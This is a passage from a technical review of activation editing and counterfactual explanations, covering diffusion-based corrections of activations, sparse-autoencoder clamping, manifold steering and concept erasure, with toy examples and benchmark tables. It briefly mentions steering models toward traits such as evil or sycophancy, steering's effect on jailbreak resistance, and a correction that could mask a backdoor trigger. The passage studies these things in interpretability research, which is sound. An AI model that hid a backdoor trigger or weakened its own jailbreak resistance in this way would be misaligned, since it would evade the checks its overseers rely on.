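Noise also weakens the edit directly. *RIDGE* (2026), a study of image editing, derives that adding the same noise to an original and an edited sample scales the difference between them by a factor of 1 − t. At t = 0.5, the difference is halved before the network takes its first step.

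### Counterfactual images

Generative models were used earlier to explain image classifiers. A counterfactual image is a slightly changed version of an image that the classifier labels differently, such as the same face with darker hair, which it no longer calls blond. The obvious way to find one, changing the pixels by following the classifier's gradient, tends to produce an adversarial example, in which an imperceptible change to the pixels causes a large change in the prediction (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025, *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*).

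They avoid this by searching through the inputs of a generator instead. They encode the image as a fairly short list of numbers z and repeat this step until the label changes:

z ← z + η∇f(G(z))

The generator G turns the numbers back into an image, f is the classifier's score for the new label, and η sets the step size. G produces every image in the search, so the search can only use changes that G can make.

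Diffusion methods restrict the search in other ways. ACE passes the classifier's gradient through the noising and denoising steps, while DiME and its faster version, FastDiME, use the gradient to guide the denoising. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with their own, DiDAE, on a classifier that detects blond hair in photographs of faces. In 98% of its training images, hair colour went together with the person's sex, so the classifier could use either.

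| Method | Search | Flips that transfer to other classifiers | Sparsity | Appearance of the edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | one direction in a latent space | 53.6% | 20.8% | hair, sex and makeup change together |
| DiDAE | one feature at a time in a latent space | 58.9% | 61.1% | photographic changes to hair or sex |
| DiME | gradient guides the denoising | 19.5% | 47.4% | faint, low-contrast changes |
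| ACE | gradient passes through the diffusion model | 25.0% | 46.7% | faint, low-contrast changes |
| FastDiME | faster version of DiME | 8.4% | 35.3% | few flips |
| SCE | like ACE, with a smoothed classifier | 96.5% | 29.5% | often masks and textures that don't belong on a face |

A higher sparsity score means fewer features changed. The last column is based on the researchers' own inspection of sample images. They ran DiME, ACE and SCE only once on this task. DiDAE made about 14 images per second, compared with 0.02 or 0.03 for those three.

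The method with the most flips made some of the least realistic images. Flipping and sparsity can also conflict. If a classifier relies about equally on hair and sex, changing only one may not flip the label, because the other still supports the old one. Changing both flips the label reliably but doesn't show which one mattered. Scoring methods by flip rate can therefore favor ambiguous explanations. In two examples from *FlowCF* (2026), every method flipped the label, but they differed in how many of six facial features they changed.

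For these reasons, Bender and colleagues give most weight to a practical test. They add the counterfactual images to the classifier's training data, with labels that discourage the shortcut, and measure how much of its remaining error disappears. DiDAE removed 35.5% of the error on the hair task and SCE removed 23.4%, but on simple artificial images SCE did better, removing 90.6% against DiDAE's 77.0%. The test shows that the images help repair a classifier, but not that each one isolates a single cause.

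### What a realistic image can hide

Suppose a classifier's score for "smiling" is s + 50p, where s measures the smile, from −1 to 1, and p measures a faint pixel pattern that stays between −0.01 and 0.01 in real photographs. A positive score means "smiling". A photograph with s = 0.4 and p = 0 scores 0.4. Changing p to −0.02 lowers the score to −0.6 and flips the label, although nobody could see the difference.

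A generator that doesn't reproduce such faint patterns would remove this change. The search would then have to reduce the smile, and the resulting realistic counterfactual would suggest that the classifier depends only on the mouth. The adversarial example shows that the classifier also depends on the pattern, which matters in ordinary photographs too. With the same smile and p = −0.01, which is within the natural range, the score is −0.1 and the label is wrong.

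*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) regards adversarial examples as untrustworthy explanations because they don't show which understandable features would have to change. That is a good objection if the explanation is for someone who wants to know what in the photograph led to the decision, but it is weaker if the aim is to find out what the classifier computes. Some methods deliberately remove evidence of what the classifier computes. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) explain classifiers that are vulnerable to adversarial examples by pruning the adversarial part of the gradient, which would reveal the vulnerability.

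An adversarial flip still doesn't prove that the classifier uses the pattern on ordinary images, since the pattern might never vary in them. Realistic edits can also produce misleading flips. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that classifiers respond erratically to small changes even among realistic images, so such a change can flip the label for a reason that doesn't hold more widely. Their method, SCE, therefore searches for counterfactuals using a smoothed copy of the classifier. They argue that correctly revealing the features a classifier uses matters more than image quality.

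### Changes nobody asked for

A generator can also make extra changes. DAE moves every image in the direction that best separates the classifier's two labels. If blond hair, makeup and sex are correlated in the data, moving in that direction changes all three.

The way diffusion models follow instructions can have the same effect. In classifier-free guidance, a common technique, the model makes one prediction with a description of the desired image and one without, then exaggerates the difference. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) observe in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* that this exaggerates everything in the description, including attributes that should stay the same. If we ask for an older version of a woman's face, for example, the guidance can strengthen female features as well as signs of age. They reduce the problem by giving each group of attributes its own guidance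 strength. This requires knowing in advance which attributes the edit should affect, and researchers studying an unfamiliar network often run the experiment to find that out.

Bender and colleagues check whether a generated image contains the intended change by converting the image back into features. In one test, they trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats and filtered its training images so that it would rely on jets of water. A linear approximation of the classifier predicted that changing the water-jet feature would flip the labels of 444 images. After the decoder produced the images, only 109 labels flipped, and in 17 of those cases the water-jet feature hadn't moved in the requested direction. The approximation may account for some of the missing flips, but the 17 cases show that a label can change for a reason other than the intended one.

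The check doesn't cover the other features, so it can't show that the remaining 92 images were free of unintended changes. In a separate experiment with railway cars, edits meant to add tracks often rearranged the whole scene. Goldwasser and Hooker propose a broader check, in which separate models predict attributes such as glasses or lipstick before and after the edit. Any change in a prediction shows what else the edit altered. This method works only for labelled attributes.

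*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that even with such checks, it can be hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier or the generator. The paper cites earlier work that instead copies regions from one real image into another, much as activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another.

### A diffusion model of activations

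Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, applied the same idea to language models. They ran web text through two Llama models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and trained diffusion models on one billion activations from the middle layer of each. The training equation is the one given above, with an activation as z₀. If û is the network's prediction of ε − z₀, each denoising step from noise level t to a lower level t′ is:

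z_t′ = z_t + û(t′ − t)

Because t′ is smaller than t, the step moves away from the noise. To correct an edited activation, they rescale its entries to a standard size, mix it with an equal amount of noise (t = 0.5), remove the noise in 20 steps, and undo the rescaling. The network then continues from the corrected activation.

They compared the diffusion models with sparse autoencoders on two measures. The first was Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets of activations. The distance between two samples of real activations gives a floor. The second was how much the language model's prediction error rises when reconstructed activations replace the originals.

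| Measure | Floor | Diffusion model | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, Llama 1B | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| Fréchet distance, Llama 8B | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |
| Added language-model loss, Llama 8B | 0 | 0.051 | 0.198 |
| Added loss, instruction-tuned Llama 8B | 0 | 0.086 | 0.222 |

In the Fréchet test, the diffusion models generated activations from pure noise, while the SAEs had the easier task of reconstructing real ones. The diffusion models still scored much better for the 1B model, but their advantage was much smaller for the 8B model, which Luo and colleagues used for most of their steering experiments.

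In those experiments, they steered with SAE features, vectors for traits such as evil or sycophancy, and a vector for positive sentiment, each at varying strengths. Another language model usually judged how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. At the same fluency, text generated with corrected activations expressed the concept more strongly. The benefit was greatest when the steering vector was longer than a typical activation.

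### What the scores establish

Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. Samples from a Gaussian fitted to the real activations would score close to the floor even if the real activations lay on a curve that the Gaussian missed. A low score is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good model of the activation manifold.

The added loss is closer to what an experimenter needs, because it measures the effect on the network. In this test, Luo and colleagues corrected activations that nobody had edited, so any added loss is a side effect of the correction. An added loss of 0.051 is small, but it is an average over all kinds of text, and the correction could still remove most of the information about a particular variable. They acknowledge that information is lost when the diffusion model receives only a noisy version of the activation.

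The correction must have done more than weaken the steering, because the corrected results were better than the original trade-off between fluency and expression of the concept. Merely undoing part of each edit would have made the text more fluent, but the text would also have expressed the concept less, which would only have moved the results along that trade-off. Weaker steering could explain why, in one comparison, a corrected edit that started at strength 3 was as fluent as an uncorrected edit at strength 2, but it could not explain the improvement over the trade-off.

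The correction may have changed more than the intended variable. The judge scored only the concept and the fluency, so text with a positive sentiment could score equally well if the correction had also changed its topic or the confidence of its tone. In one example, the prompt was a cubic equation and the steering feature stood for proper nouns and dates. The corrected output was a fluent, invented history of the equation, with dates such as 1983. This counts as better steering, but we can't tell from it which of the model's other computations the edit left unchanged.

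Success on a later task is also a poor measure of the generator itself. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains time-series models, reports that its generator's uncertainty estimates were wrong exactly where its explanations scored as most faithful. It warns that a stronger generator can raise faithfulness scores while blurring the contrast between realistic and unrealistic edits.

Luo and colleagues' model corrects each token's activation separately, so it can't detect activations that are natural individually but don't fit together across the sentence. Because it learned from ordinary web text, it may also hide a backdoor by pulling the activations of its rare trigger towards more familiar ones.

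### How a correction can remove the comparison

The earlier example of two features that always match shows how much can go wrong. The natural states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally common, and we start from (1, 1). To find out whether the network uses a or b, we change b and get (1, −1). Now suppose a perfect diffusion model corrects this state with t = 0.5. After noising, the state is:

(0.5 + 0.5ε₁, −0.5 + 0.5ε₂)

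The edited state is equally far from the two natural states, so the result of denoising depends on the noise. If ε₁ + ε₂ is positive, denoising ends at (1, 1), and otherwise it ends at (−1, −1).

| Hypothesis | Output at (1, −1), uncorrected | Output after correction |
|---|---|---|
| output = a | 1 | 1 in half of runs, −1 in half |
| output = b | −1 | 1 in half of runs, −1 in half |
| output = (a + b)/2 | 0 | 1 in half of runs, −1 in half |

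In half of the runs, the correction undoes the edit, and in the other half it changes a, which we wanted to hold fixed. Every corrected state is natural, but the three hypotheses now make the same predictions.

The correction can create a false effect. Suppose the network ignores b and we push b further, to −2. Without a correction, the output stays at 1. In 76% of runs, the correction moves the state to (−1, −1) and the output becomes −1, so the network appears to respond to b.

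Using less noise doesn't solve the problem. Let a and b instead vary continuously, following bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Their variance along the direction that separates them is then λ = 0.01, and the average share of the difference between a and b that survives a perfect correction is:

(1 − t)√(λ / ((1 − t)²λ + t²))

The first factor comes from the noising and the square root comes from the denoising. For the edit (1, −1), this gives:

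| Noise level t | Average a − b | Distance from zero, in natural standard deviations of a − b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 2.00 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 9.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.4 |

At t = 0.5, the state is close to natural, but the difference between the predictions "output = a" and "output = b" is a tenth of its original size. Detecting it against the same amount of random variation would take about 100 times as many runs. At t = 0.1, most of the difference remains, but so does most of the unrealism. The two columns fall together because the difference between a and b is the only unnatural thing about the state, and the experiment depends on that difference.

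More of the difference survives when the correlation is weaker. At t = 0.5, 58% survives with a correlation of 0.5, and 71% survives with no correlation. A diffusion correction is therefore much safer when the unrealistic part of an edit is unrelated to the variables under study. *GeoEdit* (2026) reports an image edit where the two were related. The edit, towards "an old male", pointed mostly away from the region of realistic images, and noising and denoising removed so much of it that the picture hardly changed.

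### Telling the model what the edit was for

Luo and colleagues give their diffusion model no description of the edit, but suggest giving it more information as a next step. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with text, training a diffusion model on activations paired with descriptions such as "Be helpful". To edit an activation, Shi, Zhang and colleagues run the diffusion model backwards under a description of the current state, then forwards under a description of the desired one. They add no random noise, so if the two descriptions are the same, the activation should return to its starting value, apart from numerical error. This is an advantage over Luo and colleagues' correction, which changes even unedited activations.

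UniSteer was better than four other steering methods at producing traits such as sycophancy in all three models tested. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 81.75 and a mean-difference edit scored 80.67. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores were 77.67 and 28.00. These averages leave out incoherent answers. Shi and colleagues found that when the description required a certain opening, the edits matched the direction for that requirement most closely at the start of the response. They haven't fully tested the effects on other abilities, such as mathematics and planning.

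A description would prevent the correction from undoing an edit, but it wouldn't restore the comparison between a and b. Asking for a natural state in which b is −1 gives the backtracking counterfactual, (−1, −1), which changes a too. If we also ask for a = 1, the model has no natural example to learn from. In the two-valued version with a correlation of 0.99, one example in 400 has this combination, so the model could in principle learn it. But a researcher who can identify those examples could use their activations directly.

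### Measuring what the correction does alone

The simplest control is to apply the correction without an edit. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) did this with ESM-2, a language model that predicts the amino acids in a protein, in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*. They trained an activation diffusion model like Luo and colleagues' and used it while ESM-2 rewrote proteins over 30 rounds, replacing a tenth of the amino acids in each round.

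With neither steering nor correction, the rewriting made proteins more average. Hydrophobicity, the tendency to repel water, rose by 0.35 in proteins that started low and fell by 0.28 in those that started high. With the correction, hydrophobicity rose in both groups, by 1.15 and 0.54. The correction by itself had added about 1.8 standard deviations of hydrophobicity. In another experiment, the correction increased the share of the protein that formed helices before the researchers had steered towards helices. Hinjos and Urcelay explain the hydrophobicity result by noting that moving an activation towards what is typical also moves it in a particular direction.

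They accounted for this bias by steering some proteins up and others down and comparing the two. At a medium strength, the gap in hydrophobicity was 0.08 without the correction and 1.58 with it, so the correction made the steering far more effective. The larger gap is useful evidence that the method can control hydrophobicity. It is harder to interpret as evidence about the steering direction itself, because the correction may have added other changes that normally accompany hydrophobicity, as it changed *a* in the two-feature example.

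The correction also made individual activations look more natural. Steering at the highest strength raised the diffusion model's error from 0.87 to 1.74, and one correction brought it down to 0.94. But the same model made the correction and measured the result, so this isn't independent evidence. When Hinjos and Urcelay ran the finished proteins through ESM-2 again, those made with the correction were no more typical than those made without it.

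Luo and colleagues list only steering strengths of 0.2 or higher, so the equivalent control for text is missing. Their added-loss test shows that the correction alone does little harm to prediction, but it doesn't show whether the correction makes text more positive or more sycophantic.

A full test would also measure concepts that the edit should not change. *MANCE* (2026), which removes concepts from a model's representations, starts from the hypothesis that realistic edits preserve other concepts better than unrestricted edits with the same effect on the target. The effects must match because a correction that only weakened the edit would also do less damage to other concepts. Even with matched effects, the hypothesis can hold only for concepts that vary separately from the target in natural data.

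## Realism in sparse autoencoder edits and in steering

A diffusion model learns what natural activations look like without identifying the variables inside them. With sparse autoencoders and fitted paths, the researcher starts from a feature or a concept and edits it. These edits are easier to interpret, but each method makes its own assumption about which states are natural.

### What clamping a feature changes

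Jørgensen and Hansen add back the SAE's reconstruction error, so clamping a feature to its current value leaves the activation unchanged. Without the error term, the same clamp would replace the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which could change the output for reasons unrelated to the feature.

The error term also contains everything about the original input that the SAE failed to capture. If we clamp a cooking feature to zero in a sentence about soup, some information about cooking may survive in the error, where the model can still use it.

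Clamping one feature can also affect others. Setting the feature to α moves the activation by (α − a)w, where a is the feature's old value and w is its direction. If the encoder detects a second feature along direction e, that feature's input changes by (α − a)(w · e). A small overlap between w and e is therefore harmless at low strengths but can matter at high ones. For example, if w · e is 0.05, raising the first feature from 0 to 300 adds 15 to the second feature's input, which may be enough to switch it on.

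### How a clamp leaves the natural region

Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths between 100 and 575 and kept the one that gave the best-rated text for each feature. This procedure does not limit α to values the feature reaches on ordinary text. They also clamped the feature at every token, including the marker at the start of the text. SAE features are normally zero at most tokens, so even a moderate value is unusual if it stays the same throughout a passage.

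A clamp can also separate features that normally occur together. If a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is almost always active alongside one for San Francisco, raising only the first creates a state like (1, −1) in the earlier example of two matching features. This is useful for finding out which feature the model relies on, but it is a defect if the goal is to imitate a text about the bridge.

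The third problem arises when a concept has a curved shape and no single feature covers it. Suppose a model stores the days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has learned one feature for each day, pointing from the centre to that day. We start at Monday and clamp the Thursday feature to 1. The Monday feature is still on, so the result is the sum of the two directions, which lies 0.45 from the centre and points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Clamping Thursday to 5 gives a direction within about 6 degrees of Thursday, but the state is now more than four times as far from the centre as any real day. To reach Thursday itself, we have to switch Monday off as well, which requires knowing that the two features belong to the same circle.

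In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a concept that one direction isn't enough to represent. They gave a small Llama model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict new numbers with roughly the same average and spread. As the average rose from 300 to 700, the activations followed a curve. Linear classifiers could identify nine averages with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer, but a classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only on nearby values. An SAE also has only straight directions to cover such a curve, though the study used trained classifiers and not SAE features.

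### Two benchmarks and a rebuttal

The evidence on whether SAE features are good for steering is mixed. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each layer they tested. A language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

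score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of three scores, which rate whether the text expresses the concept, is coherent and stays on topic. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero overall. If an edit is too weak, the concept is missing, and if it is too strong, the text becomes incoherent or goes off topic, so each method needs a strength in between. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than mean-difference edits, and Wu and colleagues called SAEs "not competitive".

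Jørgensen and Hansen's paper is a partial rebuttal. They suspected that researchers pick the wrong features when they rely on the usual automatic labels, so they matched features to the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They then discarded features that scored low on a measure of influence over the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. On the AxBench scale, these features scored close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but below prompting.

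The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues began with a list of concepts and tested how well each method could produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which they had found a promising feature, which makes the task easier. Their result shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but it doesn't show that an SAE has one for every concept a user might want.

A newer benchmark suggests that the filter for influence over the output was important. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, again on Gemma 2. One picks the SAE feature that best detects the target concept, and another uses the original labels. On the smaller model, both improved the overall score by less than 0.1 on English prompts. A feature that detects a concept well may do little to produce it, although Jørgensen and Hansen used a larger model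 and different layers.

### Strength and lost capability

Yang and colleagues also measured side effects that the AxBench score leaves out, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Stronger steering generally caused more of them. No activation-editing method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did without causing more side effects overall. Some weak edits improved the model's scores on unrelated tasks. Reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains, so they came from what the direction represents and not simply from slightly disturbing the activations.

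The side effects were often larger in other languages. On the smaller model, mean-difference steering increased expression of the concept by 0.31 points both in English and, on average, in four other languages. But relevance to the instruction fell by 0.27 points in English and by 0.61 in the other languages. A researcher who tested only in English would have missed much of this loss, as with the dormant changes described earlier.

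Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate the effect on the concept from the effect on general competence. They take two suitable answers to the same question, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite. If the model gives them probabilities P₊ and P₋, then:

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

If the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02, preference is 1.1 and utility is −2.4. If strong steering reduces them to 0.0006 and 0.0001, preference rises to 1.8 but utility falls to −7.3. The answer that expresses the concept is now more likely relative to the other, but the model is very unlikely to give either suitable answer.

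In their experiments, preference changed almost linearly with small edits, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues attribute both patterns to activations leaving the manifold. They multiply each effect by a factor that shrinks as the strength m moves away from a point m₀ where the steering line is thought to meet the manifold:

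D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)²/L]⁻ᵖ

L and p control how quickly the factor shrinks, and positive and negative strengths have separate values of m₀, L and p. The curves usually fit with R² above 0.95.

The good fit is weak evidence for the explanation, because the preference curve has nine free parameters and Xu and colleagues estimate the manifold's position from the curve instead of measuring it. LayerNorm alone could produce similar curves. As m grows, the added vector makes up more of the activation, so rescaling leaves less of the original information, and the result approaches a fixed state whatever the input was. Preference and utility would then level off even without a manifold.

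Straight-line steering may still be useful despite this evidence. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested mean-difference edits on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. He steered each behaviour up and down in each model, giving 56 combinations. For each combination, he chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a limit, allowing for statistical uncertainty. He then tested that strength on new questions.

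| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

Across all the edits Raj selected, the probability of the intended answer moved by an average of 12.4 percentage points on new questions. Random directions had almost no effect, even when he scaled them to disturb the model's unrelated outputs as much as the selected edits did. Moderate straight-line steering therefore often works, at least on questions with two possible answers. The low success rate at the strictest limit may partly reflect statistical uncertainty rather than real losses.

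Some effects of steering didn't show up on the three benchmarks. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on a small set of mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. When the models wrote freely, steering changed sycophancy in the intended directions, but steering hallucination either up or down slightly raised the hallucination score.

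One reason moderate edits can succeed may be that a curve is almost straight over a short distance. If we leave Monday along a tangent to the circle, a step of 0.2 takes us only 0.02 outside it, but a step of 1 takes us 0.41 outside. Raj didn't measure how natural his edited states were, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Fitting the curves

To steer over longer distances, a researcher can follow the curve that the model's activations form. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, tests this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" The other tasks involve months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

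They record the activations at layer 28, reduce them to the 64 directions in which they vary most, and average the activations that share a correct answer. This gives one point for Monday, one for Tuesday and so on. They draw a smooth curve through the points in order. For weekdays and months the curve closes into a loop, while for letters and ages it has two ends.

They fit a second curve to the model's behaviour. For each correct answer, they average the probability the model gives to each day and to all other words combined. They take the square root of each probability before fitting the curve, because the ordinary distance between two lists of square roots is proportional to Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

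To move from activation h₀ to activation h₁, they compare two paths:

straight: π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved: π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two activations along the fitted curve, and s turns a position back into an activation. At each step, the point on the path replaces the model's activation and the run continues. The two paths differ only between their shared start and end states.

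### Results in both directions

Before editing anything, Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances between activations with distances along the behaviour curve. They then followed both kinds of path in 50 steps between every pair of answers and measured how far the outputs strayed from the behaviour curve.

| Task | Correlation with behavioural distance, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line | Distance of outputs from behaviour curve, curved path | Distance of outputs, straight path |
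|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On the curved path, the model's answer moved smoothly through the neighbouring days. On the straight path, probability often jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. On average, the curved path kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to the behaviour curve than the straight path did.

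The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose the order of the points on both curves. If neighbouring points are about equally far apart, the distance between two answers along either curve mostly depends on the number of steps between them, which is the same on both curves. Two curves drawn through the days in the same scrambled order would probably also have strongly correlated distances. The steering results are better evidence, because the fitting doesn't guarantee what the model does between the points.

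Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path along the behaviour curve and searching for activations that would make the model produce the outputs along it. The search didn't use the activation curve as a target, but the activations it found followed that curve more closely than a straight line did. The R² was 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines.

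This is stronger evidence that the model's outputs depend on the bend, but two choices made agreement more likely. The search was limited to 32 of the 64 directions in which the researchers had fitted the curve, so it could not find solutions elsewhere. The R² also doesn't measure movement in directions where the curve hardly extends. The result shows that activations with natural outputs bend in a similar way within the searched space, but it doesn't rule out very different activations that produce the same outputs.

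The method also works for surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model the words from a long random walk between neighbouring squares. The activations formed a curved sheet, and the researchers could change the row without changing the column. Such an edit can be natural because the walk visits every combination of row and column.

Sarfati and colleagues found a side effect of steering in a straight line when activations lie along a curve. When they moved activations straight from those for an average of 300 towards those for an average of 700, the predicted numbers reached an average of 500 but spread out much more widely. Following the curve largely preserved the spread. The edit was meant to change only the average, so the curved path isolated that variable better.

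But a wide spread isn't always unnatural for this model. When the numbers in its prompt suddenly switched from averaging 300 to averaging 700, its predictions also spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A prompt saying that a meeting is on either Monday or Thursday should make a model divide its probability between those days, although that output would be far from the weekday curve. The curves represent the natural states for only one kind of question.

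### What the curved path cannot ask

On the ideal circle, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight path between them is 0.22 of the radius from the centre and represents no particular day. The curved path stays on the circle and passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

One hypothesis is that the later layers use only the angle of the activation. Another is that they compare the activation with each day's direction, so a state near the centre gives a less certain answer. Suppose the second rule multiplies the match with each day by 10 and converts the results into probabilities, and the first rule does the same after moving the activation out to the circle. The rules agree everywhere on the circle. At the middle of the straight path, they don't:

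| Rule | Tuesday | Wednesday | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle only | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Angle and distance from the centre | 40% | 40% | 9% | 9% |

The difference between these rules is in what Kadu and colleagues call the blind space of the curved path, so no number of steps around the circle would reveal it, but a single step through the middle could.

Neither rule explains the jumps that Wurgaft and colleagues observed on straight paths. On a flat circle, the middle of the path from Monday to Thursday is closer to Tuesday and Wednesday than to either end, so both rules favour those two days. The jumps suggest that the days also differ in directions outside the plane of the circle, or that the later layers use a different rule. The unnatural path therefore gave information about the model that the natural path could not.

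Fitting the curved path also requires assuming part of what it is meant to test. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, point out that researchers must supply the labels, the order of the points and whether the curve's ends meet. Any curve through the seven averages passes through seven realistic states, whatever their order, so producing all seven days along the curve is not evidence for the calendar order. A curve fitted in a scrambled order would be a useful control, because it would differ only in the stretches between the days.

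Oozeer and colleagues replace the fitted curve with a network that learns distances between activations from the differences between the model's outputs. The method needs a list of possible answers, but not their order or labels for individual prompts. On weekdays and months, its paths gave more natural outputs than both the straight and the fitted paths, which gives some independent support for a curved structure. On letters and ages, it did worse by the same measure. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a low-dimensional approximation can be useful, not that a smooth manifold really exists.

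### Erasing a concept without leaving the region

A curve requires a concept whose values have a known order, unlike sex or safety. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar's *MANCE* erases unordered concepts like these by estimating the natural region separately around each activation.

They first train a small network, called a probe, to predict the concept from an activation x. The probe's gradient g, scaled to length 1, is the direction in which its prediction changes fastest. They then find the natural activations closest to x and calculate the main directions in which these neighbours vary. If the columns of B are those directions and Σ is a diagonal matrix of the amount of variation along each, the editing direction is:

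d = BΣBᵀg

This removes any part of the gradient that the neighbours don't support and favours directions in which they vary a lot. With d̂ as d scaled to length 1, the update is:

x ← x − λ(x · d̂)d̂

They choose λ so that x moves no further than a set fraction of its average distance from its neighbours. They repeat this many times and train a new probe every eight rounds, in case the concept remains in a form the old probe can't detect.

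The tests covered 13 language models, with three concepts each, and 40 attributes in photographs of faces. Avitan and colleagues measured leakage, which is how much more accurately a new probe predicts the erased concept than always guessing the most common answer. They also set limits on how much accuracy a probe could lose on a concept they wanted to keep. With a limit of 1 percentage point, LEACE, an existing linear method, left an average of 19.1 points of leakage in the language models. Applying MANCE afterwards reduced this to 1.5 points.

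The best version, MANCE++, adds two simple preliminary steps. Avitan and colleagues compared it with an otherwise similar version that follows the full gradient:

| Allowed loss on the other concept | MANCE++ leakage | Settings within the limit | Leakage with the full gradient | Settings within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 | 33 of 39 | 5.7 | 20 of 39 |
| 3 points | 0.0 | 37 of 39 | 9.8 | 30 of 39 |
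| 5 points | 0.0 | 38 of 39 | 10.0 | 32 of 39 |
| 10 points | 0.0 | 39 of 39 | 9.8 | 33 of 39 |

Avitan and colleagues credit the manifold constraint for this large advantage, but the full-gradient version also dropped the individual limits on step size and used the average λ from MANCE++ for every activation. The same λ can move activations by different distances because the update multiplies λ by x · d̂. If this product is 0.1 for one activation and 10 for another, and the maximum step is 1, MANCE would set λ to 10 and 0.1 respectively, moving each activation by 1. If the full-gradient version uses the same kind of update, the average λ of 5.05 would move them by about 0.5 and 50.5. Some of the damage may therefore come from oversized steps rather than from leaving the manifold. A fairer test would keep the same step limits and remove only the projection.

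The method also has trouble with correlated concepts, as expected. If a and b have a correlation of 0.99 and the probe's gradient points only along a, the weighting turns the gradient into a direction that changes b 87% as much as a. In the photographs, Avitan and colleagues tested each erasure once with the five attributes least correlated with the target and once with the five most correlated. MANCE++ stayed within the stricter of two limits on damage for 39 of 40 targets with the least correlated attributes, but only 19 with the most correlated. It stayed within the looser limit for 40 and 34 targets, respectively.

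These results also come from probes on the edited activations. They are good evidence that MANCE removes information while preserving the concepts tested, but showing which computation uses the erased concept would require running the rest of the model on those activations and examining its outputs.

### What each method assumes about the natural region

| Method | States it treats as natural | What the researcher must supply | How it can still go wrong |
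|---|---|---|---|
| SAE clamp | sums of a few feature directions, plus the reconstruction error | a feature that matches the concept | values too high, or features active without their usual companions |
| Fitted path | one smooth curve or surface | labels and the layout of the concept | unnatural states between the averages, or a wrong layout |
| MANCE | a nearly flat patch around each activation | labels and enough natural neighbours | errors where the region bends sharply or has few examples |

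The SAE makes the weakest assumption, that any feature can take any value alongside any other. This offers little protection against unrealistic edits, but it lets researchers separate a from b. The fitted path makes the strongest assumption and can reach the fewest states, but even these aren't all natural. The point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday on the ideal circle is still 0.45 of the radius from the nearest day, compared with 0.81 for the midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday.

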